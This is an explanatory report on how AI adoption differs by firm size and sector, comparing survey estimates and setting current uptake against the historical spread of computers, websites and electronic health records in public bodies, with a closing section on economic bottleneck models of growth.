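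Part of the gap in AI use between small and large firms is probably due to the different kinds of work they do. In the spring Census figures, 39.7% of firms in the information industry used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Small firms do much of the country's construction and run many of its restaurants, and both industries are near the bottom for AI use in the Ramp data.

In health care, for example, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient businesses, according to Kent Applied. Nursing homes also bought very few computers in the 1990s, when doctors' and dentists' offices bought a fair number.

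AI use still varies with firm size within industries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and January 2026. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI, well above the rates for those industries as a whole.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

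The pattern in the UK is similar. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Among businesses with at least ten employees, use had risen from about 12% in September 2023 to 35%. AI use again varied more by industry than by size, with 58% of information and communication businesses using it, compared with 13% of construction businesses.

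Large British firms adopted AI sooner than small ones. Using the same ONS survey, the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) found that the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while the share among firms with fewer than 50 employees reached 26%.

The British government runs a separate telephone survey. Its first round, conducted in early 2025 and published in *AI Adoption Research*, found that 16% of businesses used AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. The second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Use had doubled to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Many of the new users must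 have come from the 80% that had reported no plans a year earlier.

Elsewhere in Europe, *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found AI use concentrated in larger, younger, knowledge-intensive firms in cities. Adoption seemed to require basic data skills among staff, which specialized AI skills supplemented. This would favor a young software firm over an old family workshop of the same size.

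### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

Researchers who measured AI use around the end of 2025 got very different answers.

| What the figure measures | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Whoever completes the Census form | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Whoever completes the Census form | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | Workers | 41% |
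| US workers at firms that use language models | Executives | 54% |
| Firms using AI in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executives | 69% |
| US workers at firms that use any AI | Executives | 78% |

The 18% and 32% figures come from Bonney and colleagues. The 41% figure comes from a regular survey of individuals that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) introduced in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The last three figures come from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Firm Data on AI*.

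In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) thinks the main reason for the spread between surveys is that some count firms while others count workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1% but employ 56%. The surveys also sample different mixes of firm sizes. About 90% of the Census responses come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the American part of the executive survey.

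Weighting by employment explains less of the spread than Allen suggests. Weighting the same survey this way raised Bonney and colleagues' estimate from 18% to 32%. The executives' figure, also weighted by employment, was 78%. So weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest estimates.

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services." In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function. Allen found that it more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but rose by only about half in professional services. A factory that uses AI only to write its ads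 would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Small Business Administration's lower figures for the year to August 2025 predate the change.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how AI is defined. Among American executives, the estimate falls from 78% to 54% if only language models count. The 78% figure includes older kinds of AI, such as machine learning for processing data, which someone filling in a Census form may not think of as AI.

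Even when the survey question stays the same, a short-term decline can be mistaken for the start of a slowdown. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo showed AI use at large American firms falling from about 14% to 12%. A year later, the rate for firms of the same size was around 40% and still rising, though this was measured with the broader question.

In October 2026, after an executive order from President Trump, the Census Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and adding a note that this was the new name for AI. Measured use barely moved, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2% and then 25.0%. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) found that 13.9% of businesses now said they didn't know if they used AI. That share was 10% to 11% at the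 end of 2025, according to Allen, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

These answers lower the estimate because the Bureau includes them in the total. Excluding them would raise a rate of 25% to about 29%.

Executives may know more than whoever completes the Census form, but they may also be under more pressure to say their firm uses AI. A chief executive who has told investors about an AI strategy is unlikely to report that the firm doesn't use AI. Allen raises this possibility but can't measure it.

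### Staff who use AI without a company decision

Bonney and colleagues found that employees sometimes use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it, and that some firms adopt AI without any of their workers using it for tasks.

Comparing two of the American surveys suggests that firms leave a lot of this use unreported. In the Census data, firms that reported workers using AI for tasks had 41% of employment. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. If all of those workers were at firms that reported AI use, everyone at those firms would have to be using it. That isn't plausible, so many people must be using AI at firms that didn't report it. Bick and colleagues also count government workers and the self-employed, but those groups would have to use AI far more than everyone else to explain the result.

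Allen doubts that hidden AI use is still a major reason surveys differ, because executives report such high rates of use. But those rates only suggest that executives know about the use, and the person who fills in the Census form at a large company may not know about it.

Usage records support the same conclusion. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers at organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise sent many more messages than senior staff did. These workers are also the least likely to answer a survey on the firm's behalf.

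In the UK, 55% of employed and self-employed people told the ONS they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses with at least ten employees. The figure for individuals includes education, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

British estimates of how many firms use AI vary almost as widely as American ones. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of 1,320 small firms surveyed used AI regularly. The government's telephone survey found 32%. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports that the British Chambers of Commerce found 54%, and the executives' figure for the UK was 71%. Businesses that answer a chamber of commerce's survey may be better connected and more ambitious than average.

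### How much firms use AI

Firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of these firms), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Where workers used AI for tasks, they used it mainly for writing, analyzing documents and finding information. Counting functions probably understates how deeply small firms use AI, since a roofing contractor with three employees, for example, may not have a strategy department.

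The average number of AI technologies used by British businesses with AI rose from 1.4 in September 2023 to 1.6 in June 2026. The share of businesses using AI nearly tripled, but the typical user hardly broadened its use. The number of technologies is a crude measure, because a business can use one technology much more heavily without adding another.

In June 2026 the ONS also began asking how extensively businesses used AI. Only 10% of AI users with at least ten employees said extensively. The share was 17% among users with up to nine employees and 9% among users with 250 or more. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates shows that about 4.8% of all the smallest businesses and 4.4% of all the largest use AI extensively, so the gap between small and large disappears on this measure.

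The ONS treats these answers as early indications, and large businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. But the SME Web figures are similar. They show that 6% of small British firms have built AI into daily work across the business.

Workers' reports show the same shallow use. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week, according to figures Allen compiled. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that the share reached half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks.

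Cost no longer seems to be the main obstacle for firms. In the ONS survey, between 7% and 14% of businesses, depending on their size, said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI. In 2021, about 43% of American factory managers said the same. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with firms moving from building models to renting them. British businesses with 100 to 249 employees were the most likely to report a lack of expertise, at around 18%. They may be large enough to attempt a complicated project but too small to employ a specialist.

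### Effects on jobs and productivity

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

Small and large American firms report similar effects of AI on employment. In the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. The high share reporting no effect is unsurprising, because most of these firms weren't using AI.

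The productivity answers are also less discouraging than they look, because the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled a person's speed during those hours, it would save about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or 4%, and many workers don't use AI at all. An executive would have trouble seeing such a small gain in three years of sales figures, which also reflect changes in prices, customers and staff.

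Shallow use is a likely reason for the small effects. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that informal AI use can be widespread but have limited effect on productivity if firms haven't made the other investments and changes that AI requires.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms with broader AI use performed better commercially. This could mean that broader use improves performance, or that successful firms have more money and time to spend on AI. Research on office computers in the 1990s supported the second explanation. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were also more likely to have cut jobs. Using AI for individual tasks was not linked to job cuts once the researchers accounted for those deeper changes.

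The executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7% on average. Those in the US predict a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about three quarters of a percentage point a year, which is much closer to Cowen's forecast than to Amodei's. Executives at larger firms expect bigger gains, so executives as a group don't expect small firms to catch up through AI.

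### AI, the personal computer and the internet at the same age

Individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. Nearly 40% of American adults were using generative AI about two years after its first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat's account of research by Bick and colleagues. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that adoption had reached 54.6% by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

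Bick and colleagues attribute AI's lead over early computers mainly to greater use at home, which probably reflects AI's lower price and greater portability. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive desktop computer, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

AI has also spread faster at work than the personal computer did. Three years after AI tools were released, 41% of American workers were using them for their jobs. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about 25% of workers used a computer at work, and some of those used mainframe terminals. But AI's lead depends on counting occasional users. Only 12% of workers used AI daily after three years, and a clerk who had a computer in 1984 may well have used it every day.

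Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly than they adopted the internet. In 2000, about five years after the internet opened to business, 76% of American manufacturing plants with 20 to 49 workers and 47% of those with one to four had internet access. By a similar count, AI has been available to businesses for nearly four years, and around 23% of firms in each size group use it.

That comparison is biased against AI because it counts any plant with internet access, but only firms that used AI in the last two weeks. Almost any firm with an internet connection has access to AI today, but many either have no use for it that they think is worth the trouble or have a survey respondent who doesn't know the firm uses it.

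The gap between large and small firms looks smaller for AI than for earlier technologies. The largest firms are 1.7 times as likely to use AI as the smallest. In 2000, the largest plants were twice as likely to have internet access as the smallest, and in 1988 they were 2.5 times as likely to use computer-aided design as plants with 20 to 99 workers. The estimated lag is a little over a year for AI, up to five years for internet access, and seven or eight years for using a personal computer at work.

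A firm's lag in adopting a technology can't exceed the technology's age, so no firm could have been ten years behind on AI by 2026. If growth in AI use slowed among small firms over the next few years but continued among large ones, the lag would lengthen, and we couldn't have predicted this from current figures.

Businesses that use AI do not clearly use it more deeply than early adopters used the internet. At the end of 2000, about one in seven online American establishments with at least 100 workers used the internet deeply. In the UK in 2026, about one in ten AI-using businesses with at least ten employees use AI extensively. The definitions differ, since the internet researchers required at least two substantial projects and the ONS relies on a business's own judgment.

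The difference between using AI extensively and changing how work is done matters most for small firms. In the 1988 factory survey, small plants were furthest behind in using many technologies together, while the ONS figures show no such gap for AI. But a five-person design studio can truthfully report extensive use because everyone has a chatbot open all day, even if the studio still takes orders, checks work and sends invoices as it did before.

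## How public bodies took up computers, websites and AI

In 2000, 83% of the American local governments that answered a national survey had a website, but fewer than 3% of those with a site let residents pay taxes on it. By 2011, 36% did. Small governments had also been slow to buy computers. Most federal AI projects are still pilots or plans. American hospitals had been slow to adopt electronic records, but they did so within a few years once the federal government paid them to and threatened to cut their income if they didn't.

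### Computers in small town halls

A national survey in the mid-1970s, reported by Kenneth Kraemer, found that the vast majority of cities with more than 50,000 people used computers, but fewer than half of smaller communities did. Norris (1983), in *Computers and Small Local Governments*, examined whether cheaper machines had changed this. He surveyed 90 cities with fewer than 50,000 people and 75 counties with fewer than 100,000, in seven plains and mountain states.

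Just over half of them, 53%, used a computer. Norris called this a 17% increase since Kraemer's survey, which would put the earlier share at about 46%, or 36% if he meant percentage points. Either way, use had grown by only one or two points a year, while computers became far cheaper and vendors began selling complete packages to local governments. The comparison is rough because Kraemer's survey was national.

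Larger governments were still much more likely to use computers. Among governments serving 10,000 people or more, 76% used them, compared with 55% of those serving 5,000 to 9,999 and 41% of those serving fewer than 5,000. With adoption rising one or two percentage points a year, the smallest governments would have needed at least 16 years to reach the largest group's level.

About 31% of the governments with computers described their finances as tight, as did 32% of those without, although Norris had expected a shortage of money to explain who had a computer. This test is weak because he had only one official's opinion of each government's finances. The way a city was run did seem to matter. Among cities where the council hired a professional manager, 91% used computers, compared with 53% of those run by a mayor and council. Norris didn't adjust this comparison for city size, and cities with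 managers may have been larger.

The governments that had computers used them for an average of five functions, mostly payroll, accounting, budgeting and utility bills. Of these governments, 34% were planning a purchase within two years, compared with 16% of those without computers, so the gap between the two groups could have grown.

The personal computer, then called the microcomputer, looked likely to help small places catch up. *Microcomputers and City Governments* (Norris and Webb, 1983) found that 13% of the 2,433 city governments that answered its survey had one. Among the cities without one, 26% said they lacked the funds, 26% already had a central computer system, 23% saw no need and 21% weren't sure it would be useful. Only the first reason is clearly about being unable to afford one. Some cities also lacked the knowledge to answer. Nearly 230 named a machine that wasn't a microcomputer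 or gave a reply that Norris and Webb couldn't interpret.

By 1993, many American cities used only personal computers. Norris and Kraemer (1996), in *Mainframe and PC Computing in American Cities*, used a survey from that year to compare them with cities that had a central system. The PC-only cities had automated fewer functions, had fewer staff who used computers, and were less likely to have the newest technology. They also reported slightly fewer problems, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

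Norris and Kraemer blame the lack of permanent support in PC-only cities. These cities relied on improvised fixes, outside contractors or whichever employee was good with computers, so they never built up the skills that central computing departments had. PC-only cities were presumably smaller on average, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an organization loses something by skipping a generation of technology. Cities with central systems seem to have had staff who knew how to introduce the next system, whereas the large mainframe users that Bresnahan and Greenstein studied were slowed down by their old systems.

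### Websites without transactions

The best record of how local governments used the internet comes from surveys by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers. *Is Your Local Government Plugged In?* (Norris, Fletcher and Holden, 2001) describes the 2000 survey. ICMA and a partner organization sent that survey to 3,749 governments, nearly all of them counties or municipalities with more than 10,000 people, and half replied. ICMA's *Electronic Government 2002* (2002), *Electronic Government 2004* (2004) and *Electronic Government 2011* (2011) cover later surveys.

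| Survey | Smallest municipalities covered | Have a website | Take service requests online | Take utility payments online | Take tax payments online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Mostly 10,000 people | 83% | 18% | 2% | 3% |
| 2002 | 2,500 people | 74% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| 2004 | 2,500 people | 91% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| 2011 | 10,000 people | 97% | 57% | 53% | 36% |

For 2000, the last three columns are shares of only those governments that had a website. An example of a service request is asking the council to fill a pothole.

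Website ownership appears to fall between 2000 and 2002 because ICMA began including places with 2,500 to 10,000 people, many of which had no site yet but soon got one. If growth was steady between 2002 and 2004, the wider group passed the larger places' 2000 level around spring 2003, two and a half years later. The lag for the small places alone must have been somewhat longer, since the wider group also includes large ones.

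Wisconsin's state auditors found a similar gap by size. In late 2001, 69 of the 71 Wisconsin communities with more than 25,000 people had a website, compared with 54 of the 77 with 10,000 to 25,000 (Bezruki, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2001, *Local E-Government Services*). Most of the local governments that answered the auditors' survey had spent less than $5,000 to develop and launch their sites.

Far fewer local governments let people do business on their sites. Two-thirds of the 225 Wisconsin sites the auditors reviewed mainly published information, such as meeting minutes. Only 25 local governments in the state could take any payments online. Norris and Moon (2005), in *Advancing E-Government at the Grassroots*, compared the 2000 and 2002 national surveys and also found that local governments were adopting websites rapidly, but online transactions and systems that worked together much more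 slowly.

The 2011 figures show progress, but they probably make local governments look better than they were. ICMA had gone back to surveying only places with at least 10,000 people, and just 30% replied. Managers who were proud of their websites may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them.

All of these surveys leave out most of the country's municipalities. *Adoption of e-government services by small municipalities* (Chen and Kim, 2019) reports that 76% of American municipalities have 5,000 people or fewer. These small municipalities serve a much smaller share of the population, so the omission matters less for estimating total output than for counting organizations.

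### Why the stage models failed

Consultants and academics expected local governments to adopt the internet in stages. Bezruki and colleagues describe a typical version, which the consulting firm Gartner presented to Wisconsin officials in June 2001. A government would begin with a simple presence on the internet. It would then exchange information and emails with residents, and later let them conduct business online. Finally, it would redesign its own procedures around the technology.

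Most governments made little progress toward interactive online services. In 2011, ICMA asked them to rate their online services from 1 (one-way communication to citizens) to 5 (mostly interactive). More than half chose 1 or 2, and 4% chose 5. Governments often used new technology as another way to publish information. By 2011, two-thirds used social media, and nearly two-thirds of those used it entirely or mainly for one-way communication.

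Governments also did not follow the stages in order. In 2000, 53% were buying supplies online, though hardly any accepted payments. Between 2002 and 2004, the share with a website rose by 17 points, while the share taking service requests online stayed at about 30%. Many of the newcomers had probably put up simple sites, which would hold the average down, but if governments were progressing steadily, it should still have risen at least a little.

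Local governments were slower to accept applications online than they had expected. Of those that had a website in 2000 or planned one within a year, 42% said they planned to accept permit applications online and 35% business license applications. In 2011, only 34% accepted permit applications online and 22% accepted license applications. Online payments grew more than planned. In 2000, 33% planned to take utility payments online and 23% planned to take taxes, and by 2011 the shares doing so were well above those figures.

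Co-invention may explain the difference. A town can buy a payment page from an outside company and receive the money in its account, and in 2011, 45% of governments outsourced their online payments to a software provider. An outside company can't move permit applications online on its own, because each application has to reach the right planner with the right drawings attached, and the planner has to stop working from a paper file.

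In 2000, 36% of governments said e-government had led them to redesign their procedures, and in 2011, 34% did. Only about 42% of the governments in the 2000 survey answered this question, so the comparison is imprecise, but it shows no sign of a general move towards Gartner's last phase. In 2011, only 24% said their administrative costs had fallen and only 8% said they had fewer staff in their departments. Half said their information technology (IT) staff were busier than before.

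Public bodies find it hard to save money by putting services online because they can rarely close the counter, and they have to pay for both until nearly everyone goes online. A bank can push customers towards its app by shutting branches, but a town has to serve the resident who turns up with a check. In 2004, 95% of governments with online services still offered most of them on paper or in person as well.

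Demand for online services was sometimes very low. In Wisconsin, 23 local governments used a national firm to collect property taxes online, and the firm charged taxpayers a fee of $68 on the average bill of $2,017. The governments estimated that fewer than 1% of taxpayers used the service, probably because mailing a payment took only a 34-cent stamp. Given those figures, it was sensible for a town to wait.

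Norris and Christopher Reddick later compared local e-government with the early predictions. According to a summary by UMBC, where Norris taught, they found that it had not produced the predicted results and remained mainly a way to deliver information and services online. *Computers and Administrative Reform*, which is skeptical of technology's promoters, looks for explanations in "the realities of management motives and behavior." The stage models left these out, describing what the technology made possible and assuming that managers would want it.

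### When the government paid: electronic health records

American hospitals were just as slow to adopt electronic records until 2009. A national survey by Ashish Jha and colleagues, published that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that about 9% had even a basic system. Larger hospitals were more likely to have one.

Congress then passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals money from 2011 if they used certified electronic records in specified ways. From 2015, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, reduced payments to hospitals that didn't meet these requirements. By then, just over 80% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic records system. The share was about the same among small rural hospitals, so the gap between large and small hospitals had almost closed on this measure.

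The payment formula suited small hospitals because the subsidy was mostly fixed, which offset the fixed cost of a new system that weighs most on small organizations. An ordinary hospital's payment was $2 million, plus $200 for each patient discharged between the 1,150th and the 23,000th in a year. The government then adjusted the total for the share of patients on Medicare and reduced it over four years. Before those adjustments, a hospital with 1,100 discharges qualified for $2 million, and one with ten times as many qualified for just under $4 million. A separate rule reimbursed the smallest rural hospitals, known as critical access hospitals, for part of what they spent.

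Hospitals might have bought the systems anyway as prices fell. Julia Adler-Milstein and Jha tested this in a 2017 article in *Health Affairs* by comparing hospitals that could get the money with those that couldn't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among ineligible ones. If growth among eligible hospitals would otherwise have risen by as much as it did among ineligible ones, the law added about 7.8 points a year, more than half of the 14.2.

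The gap remained in how hospitals used the records. Another 2017 study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues listed ten ways of using the data to measure a hospital's performance, such as tracking how well it followed treatment guidelines. Only 37.5% of hospitals used at least eight, and critical access hospitals had 42% lower odds of doing so than other hospitals. The government had paid for a system and a list of required uses. Small hospitals met those requirements, but anything further still depended on their own staff and time.

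HITECH shows that a slow sector can adopt new technology within about five years, though it cost the federal government tens of billions of dollars. The precedent is less encouraging for AI, because regulators could write down what a health record system had to do and certify the products that did it. A rule written in 2025 about what an AI system must do would have been out of date within a year.

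### AI in federal agencies

The US government requires its agencies to publish lists of their AI projects, which it calls use cases. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzes the lists from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 use cases, 69% more than the year before and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer instructions on what to report account for some of the growth.

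A few large agencies report most of the projects. In each of the three years, five agencies accounted for over half of the total. The table shows the average number of use cases at each reporting agency:

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 employees | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| 1,000–14,999 employees | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Fewer than 1,000 employees | 11 | 4 | 5 |

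The large agencies' share of all use cases rose from 69% to 76%. Brookings attributes part of the difference to the agencies' missions and says uneven resources may explain some of the rest.

These figures don't show that small agencies use AI less intensively. An agency with 500 staff and five use cases has ten for every 1,000 employees, while one with 100,000 staff and 211 use cases has about two. A use case can be anything from a small trial to a tool that a whole department relies on. The growth rates are better evidence of a widening gap, since the average number of use cases rose by 85% at large agencies and by 50% at midsize ones. But no small agency reported any use cases in 2023, so the smallest are at least starting to use AI.

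Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or had not reached the pilot stage. Contractors worked on 72% of the projects in full use, but only about half of those not yet in use. Brookings suggests this could mean either that agencies are getting better at building their own tools, or that they can build a prototype but need a vendor to make it work at scale. The second explanation would fit the history of local government websites.

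Skilled staff are scarce. The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of the listings mentioned AI. The Biden administration hired AI specialists in 2024, but the job cuts of early 2025 probably removed some of them, according to Brookings, because new federal employees are easier to dismiss.

The budget calendar also delays adoption, even at agencies with skilled staff. Agencies begin planning a year and a half before the financial year starts. For the year that started in October 2026, they would have begun in about April 2025, four months before OpenAI released GPT-5. A special fund for technology projects gives agencies some flexibility, but critics say the application process is difficult.

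### Hospitals, schools and the choice not to adopt

No federal rule requires town councils to list their AI projects, so there is less data on local government than on federal agencies. Hospital use is easier to track. The federal office for health IT found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. This is mostly software that estimates risks, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate, not chatbots. About half of critical access hospitals used it, compared with about 80% of other hospitals.

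Belonging to a larger group made an even bigger difference. About 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. A small hospital in a group can use software that the group has already chosen and tested. Most hospitals with predictive AI got it from the company that supplied their records system, so the money spent on those systems under HITECH is still helping hospitals adopt technology that few people anticipated in 2009.

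The research organization RAND found that by autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty school districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Lack of money and staff time is a likely cause, though some of the poorer districts may have had other priorities.

The two largest school districts in the country have large budgets and technical staff but chose to restrict students' use of AI. In September 2026, according to Education Week, New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These decisions don't stop the districts' administrators from using AI.

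Surveys count a school district that has banned AI and one that can't get it working as non-users, but the difference matters for a forecast. A school board can lift a ban at one meeting, and a well-equipped district could then have AI in every classroom within a year. A district with no technical staff still couldn't use it, whatever the board decided. Bans can also spread quickly, so refusals are likely to produce sudden jumps and drops in adoption instead of the smooth S-curve.

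It can be hard to tell whether an organization lacks the capacity to adopt a technology or has chosen not to. An official who doesn't understand a technology may forbid it to be safe, and Brookings found that senior federal officials sometimes had no time to learn about AI. One test is whether the organization would adopt the technology if it had free software and a trained employee. If so, the problem was capacity, but if it would still refuse, it has made a choice. That choice may be a good one for a school, for example, because the evidence on whether AI helps students learn is mixed.

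### No rivals to replace them

The adoption rate among firms can rise because slow adopters close. A county government that still keeps its permits on paper loses few residents to better-run counties, and it continues to collect taxes and issue permits, though slowly. The new firms that Patel and others expect to grow at the expense of old ones can sell to the county, but they can't replace it.

Incentives inside public bodies also favor waiting. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) points out that staff and agencies take a risk when they try something new and gain little from cutting costs or improving a service. Technology companies, by contrast, face what she calls the "adapt-or-die pressure" of the market. An official whose AI system wrongly refuses someone a pension may be called before a legislative committee, while taking eight weeks to approve the pension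 correctly is considered normal.

Some public services face competition. Families can leave a school district for a private school, and a small hospital that loses money may close or join a larger group. Joining a group seems to be an effective way for a hospital to get AI. A higher level of government can also step in, as Congress did with health records. But these pressures come from outside and at irregular times, so the parts of the economy that Cowen calls sluggish could stay slow for much longer than a badly run firm can survive.

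### Forethought's two warnings

Vaintrob is less concerned with growth than with whether the US government could still do its job. She thinks it is falling behind the private sector on AI and expects the gap to widen, because the causes of delay persist while leading companies get better at using AI with practice. In April 2025 she noted that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as government ones. She also noted that the Department of Defense had 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole.

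She adds that if AI improves faster and faster, an agency that stays a fixed number of years behind will fall further behind in capability. If capability doubles every year and the agency runs two years behind, it is at 1 when the leaders are at 4, and at 16 when they are at 64. The difference grows from 3 to 48, but the agency always has a quarter of the leaders' capability. Whether this leaves it worse off depends on its job. An agency that has to detect fraud by people with better AI might care mostly about the ratio, while one that has to understand what the newest systems can do may be overwhelmed by the difference.

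One of the two outcomes Vaintrob warns of is "state capacity collapse," in which the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. AI companies would in practice regulate themselves, and whoever had the best AI would gain political power. She recommends preparing substitutes, such as institutions in other countries and independent auditors who can test AI systems without federal help.

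In the other, the government moves slowly for years and then adopts AI in a rush, after a crisis or a change of political priorities. Agencies would skip testing and security checks. They would also have little experience to help them judge the systems they were buying, which would be more powerful and, she expects, come from fewer suppliers. She suggests training teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice. She recognizes that adopting AI early has dangers too, including that officials may come to depend on it or lose their sense of the risks.

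Some readers have objected that the government lacks the will to regulate AI, not the ability, and that using more AI won't supply the will. Using more AI might even weaken that will, since officials who rely on a company's product have a reason not to restrict the company. Vaintrob herself worries that Microsoft may already have this kind of influence. One answer is that a government with no expertise and a single supplier would be in an even weaker position. That is a better argument for hiring technical staff and buying from several companies than for putting AI into as many agencies as possible.

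A related objection is that federal purchases would speed up the development of dangerous systems by increasing AI companies' revenue. The effect is probably small, because private customers and investors supply most of the industry's money. A government's own use of AI could matter in the years before AI is powerful enough to threaten people's survival, when officials have to check companies' claims about safety, but it might make no difference after that.

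A crisis could make agencies adopt AI in a hurry. For example, if a foreign government broke into federal computers and exposed their weak defenses, an administration could demand AI-based security at once. Critics also object that a conspicuous failure of an AI system should discourage agencies from adopting AI, but the crisis might not involve such a failure.

There is little direct evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The federal lists offer some indirect support for the worry about safeguards. Agencies must describe how they manage the risks of AI projects that serve as the main basis for important decisions. In 2025, more than 85% of such projects already in use lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings. Some agencies may have managed the risks without writing it down, but they still missed a basic requirement when nobody was forcing them to hurry.

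Health records are the nearest thing to a test of rapid adoption under pressure. Hospitals had deadlines and money at stake, and most installed electronic systems within about five years without a disaster. But many of the systems couldn't easily exchange records, and in 2016 Congress passed another law against companies and hospitals that blocked data sharing. By then the hospitals had paid for the systems and trained their staff on them, which made a bad choice expensive to undo.

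## How much slow organizations can hold back total output

Slow organizations can limit total output if they make things that buyers need and can't get elsewhere, but output can still grow very fast for years before reaching that limit. For example, if 40% of the economy stood still while the rest became ten times as productive over a decade, total output could grow by 8% to 10% a year on plausible assumptions.

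### Cost disease and bottlenecks

Cowen's argument starts from Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-growing services take a growing share of spending and hold back the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what an economy does well.

Aghion and colleagues built a model in which the economy needs a fixed range of goods, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines make the automated goods, and people make the rest. Automating another good raises the share of spending that goes to machine-made goods. But as machines accumulate, their products get cheaper and buyers want only a little more of them, so their share of spending tends to fall.

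In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining goods each year. The range of goods that people make shrinks towards nothing, yet people still earn about two-thirds of GDP, and growth settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating. This might explain the long record of 2% growth that puzzles Cowen, since the economy may have needed electricity, engines and computers just to keep growing at that rate.

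### Charles Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the three co-authors, has since developed the argument further in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

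Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at part of the economy and nothing else changed. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 - s))^(σ / (1 - σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. With the same elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by about 19%.

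Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports the same 19% gain from automating half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result when the elasticity is 0.2, so Jones seems to have adopted a stricter assumption about bottlenecks.

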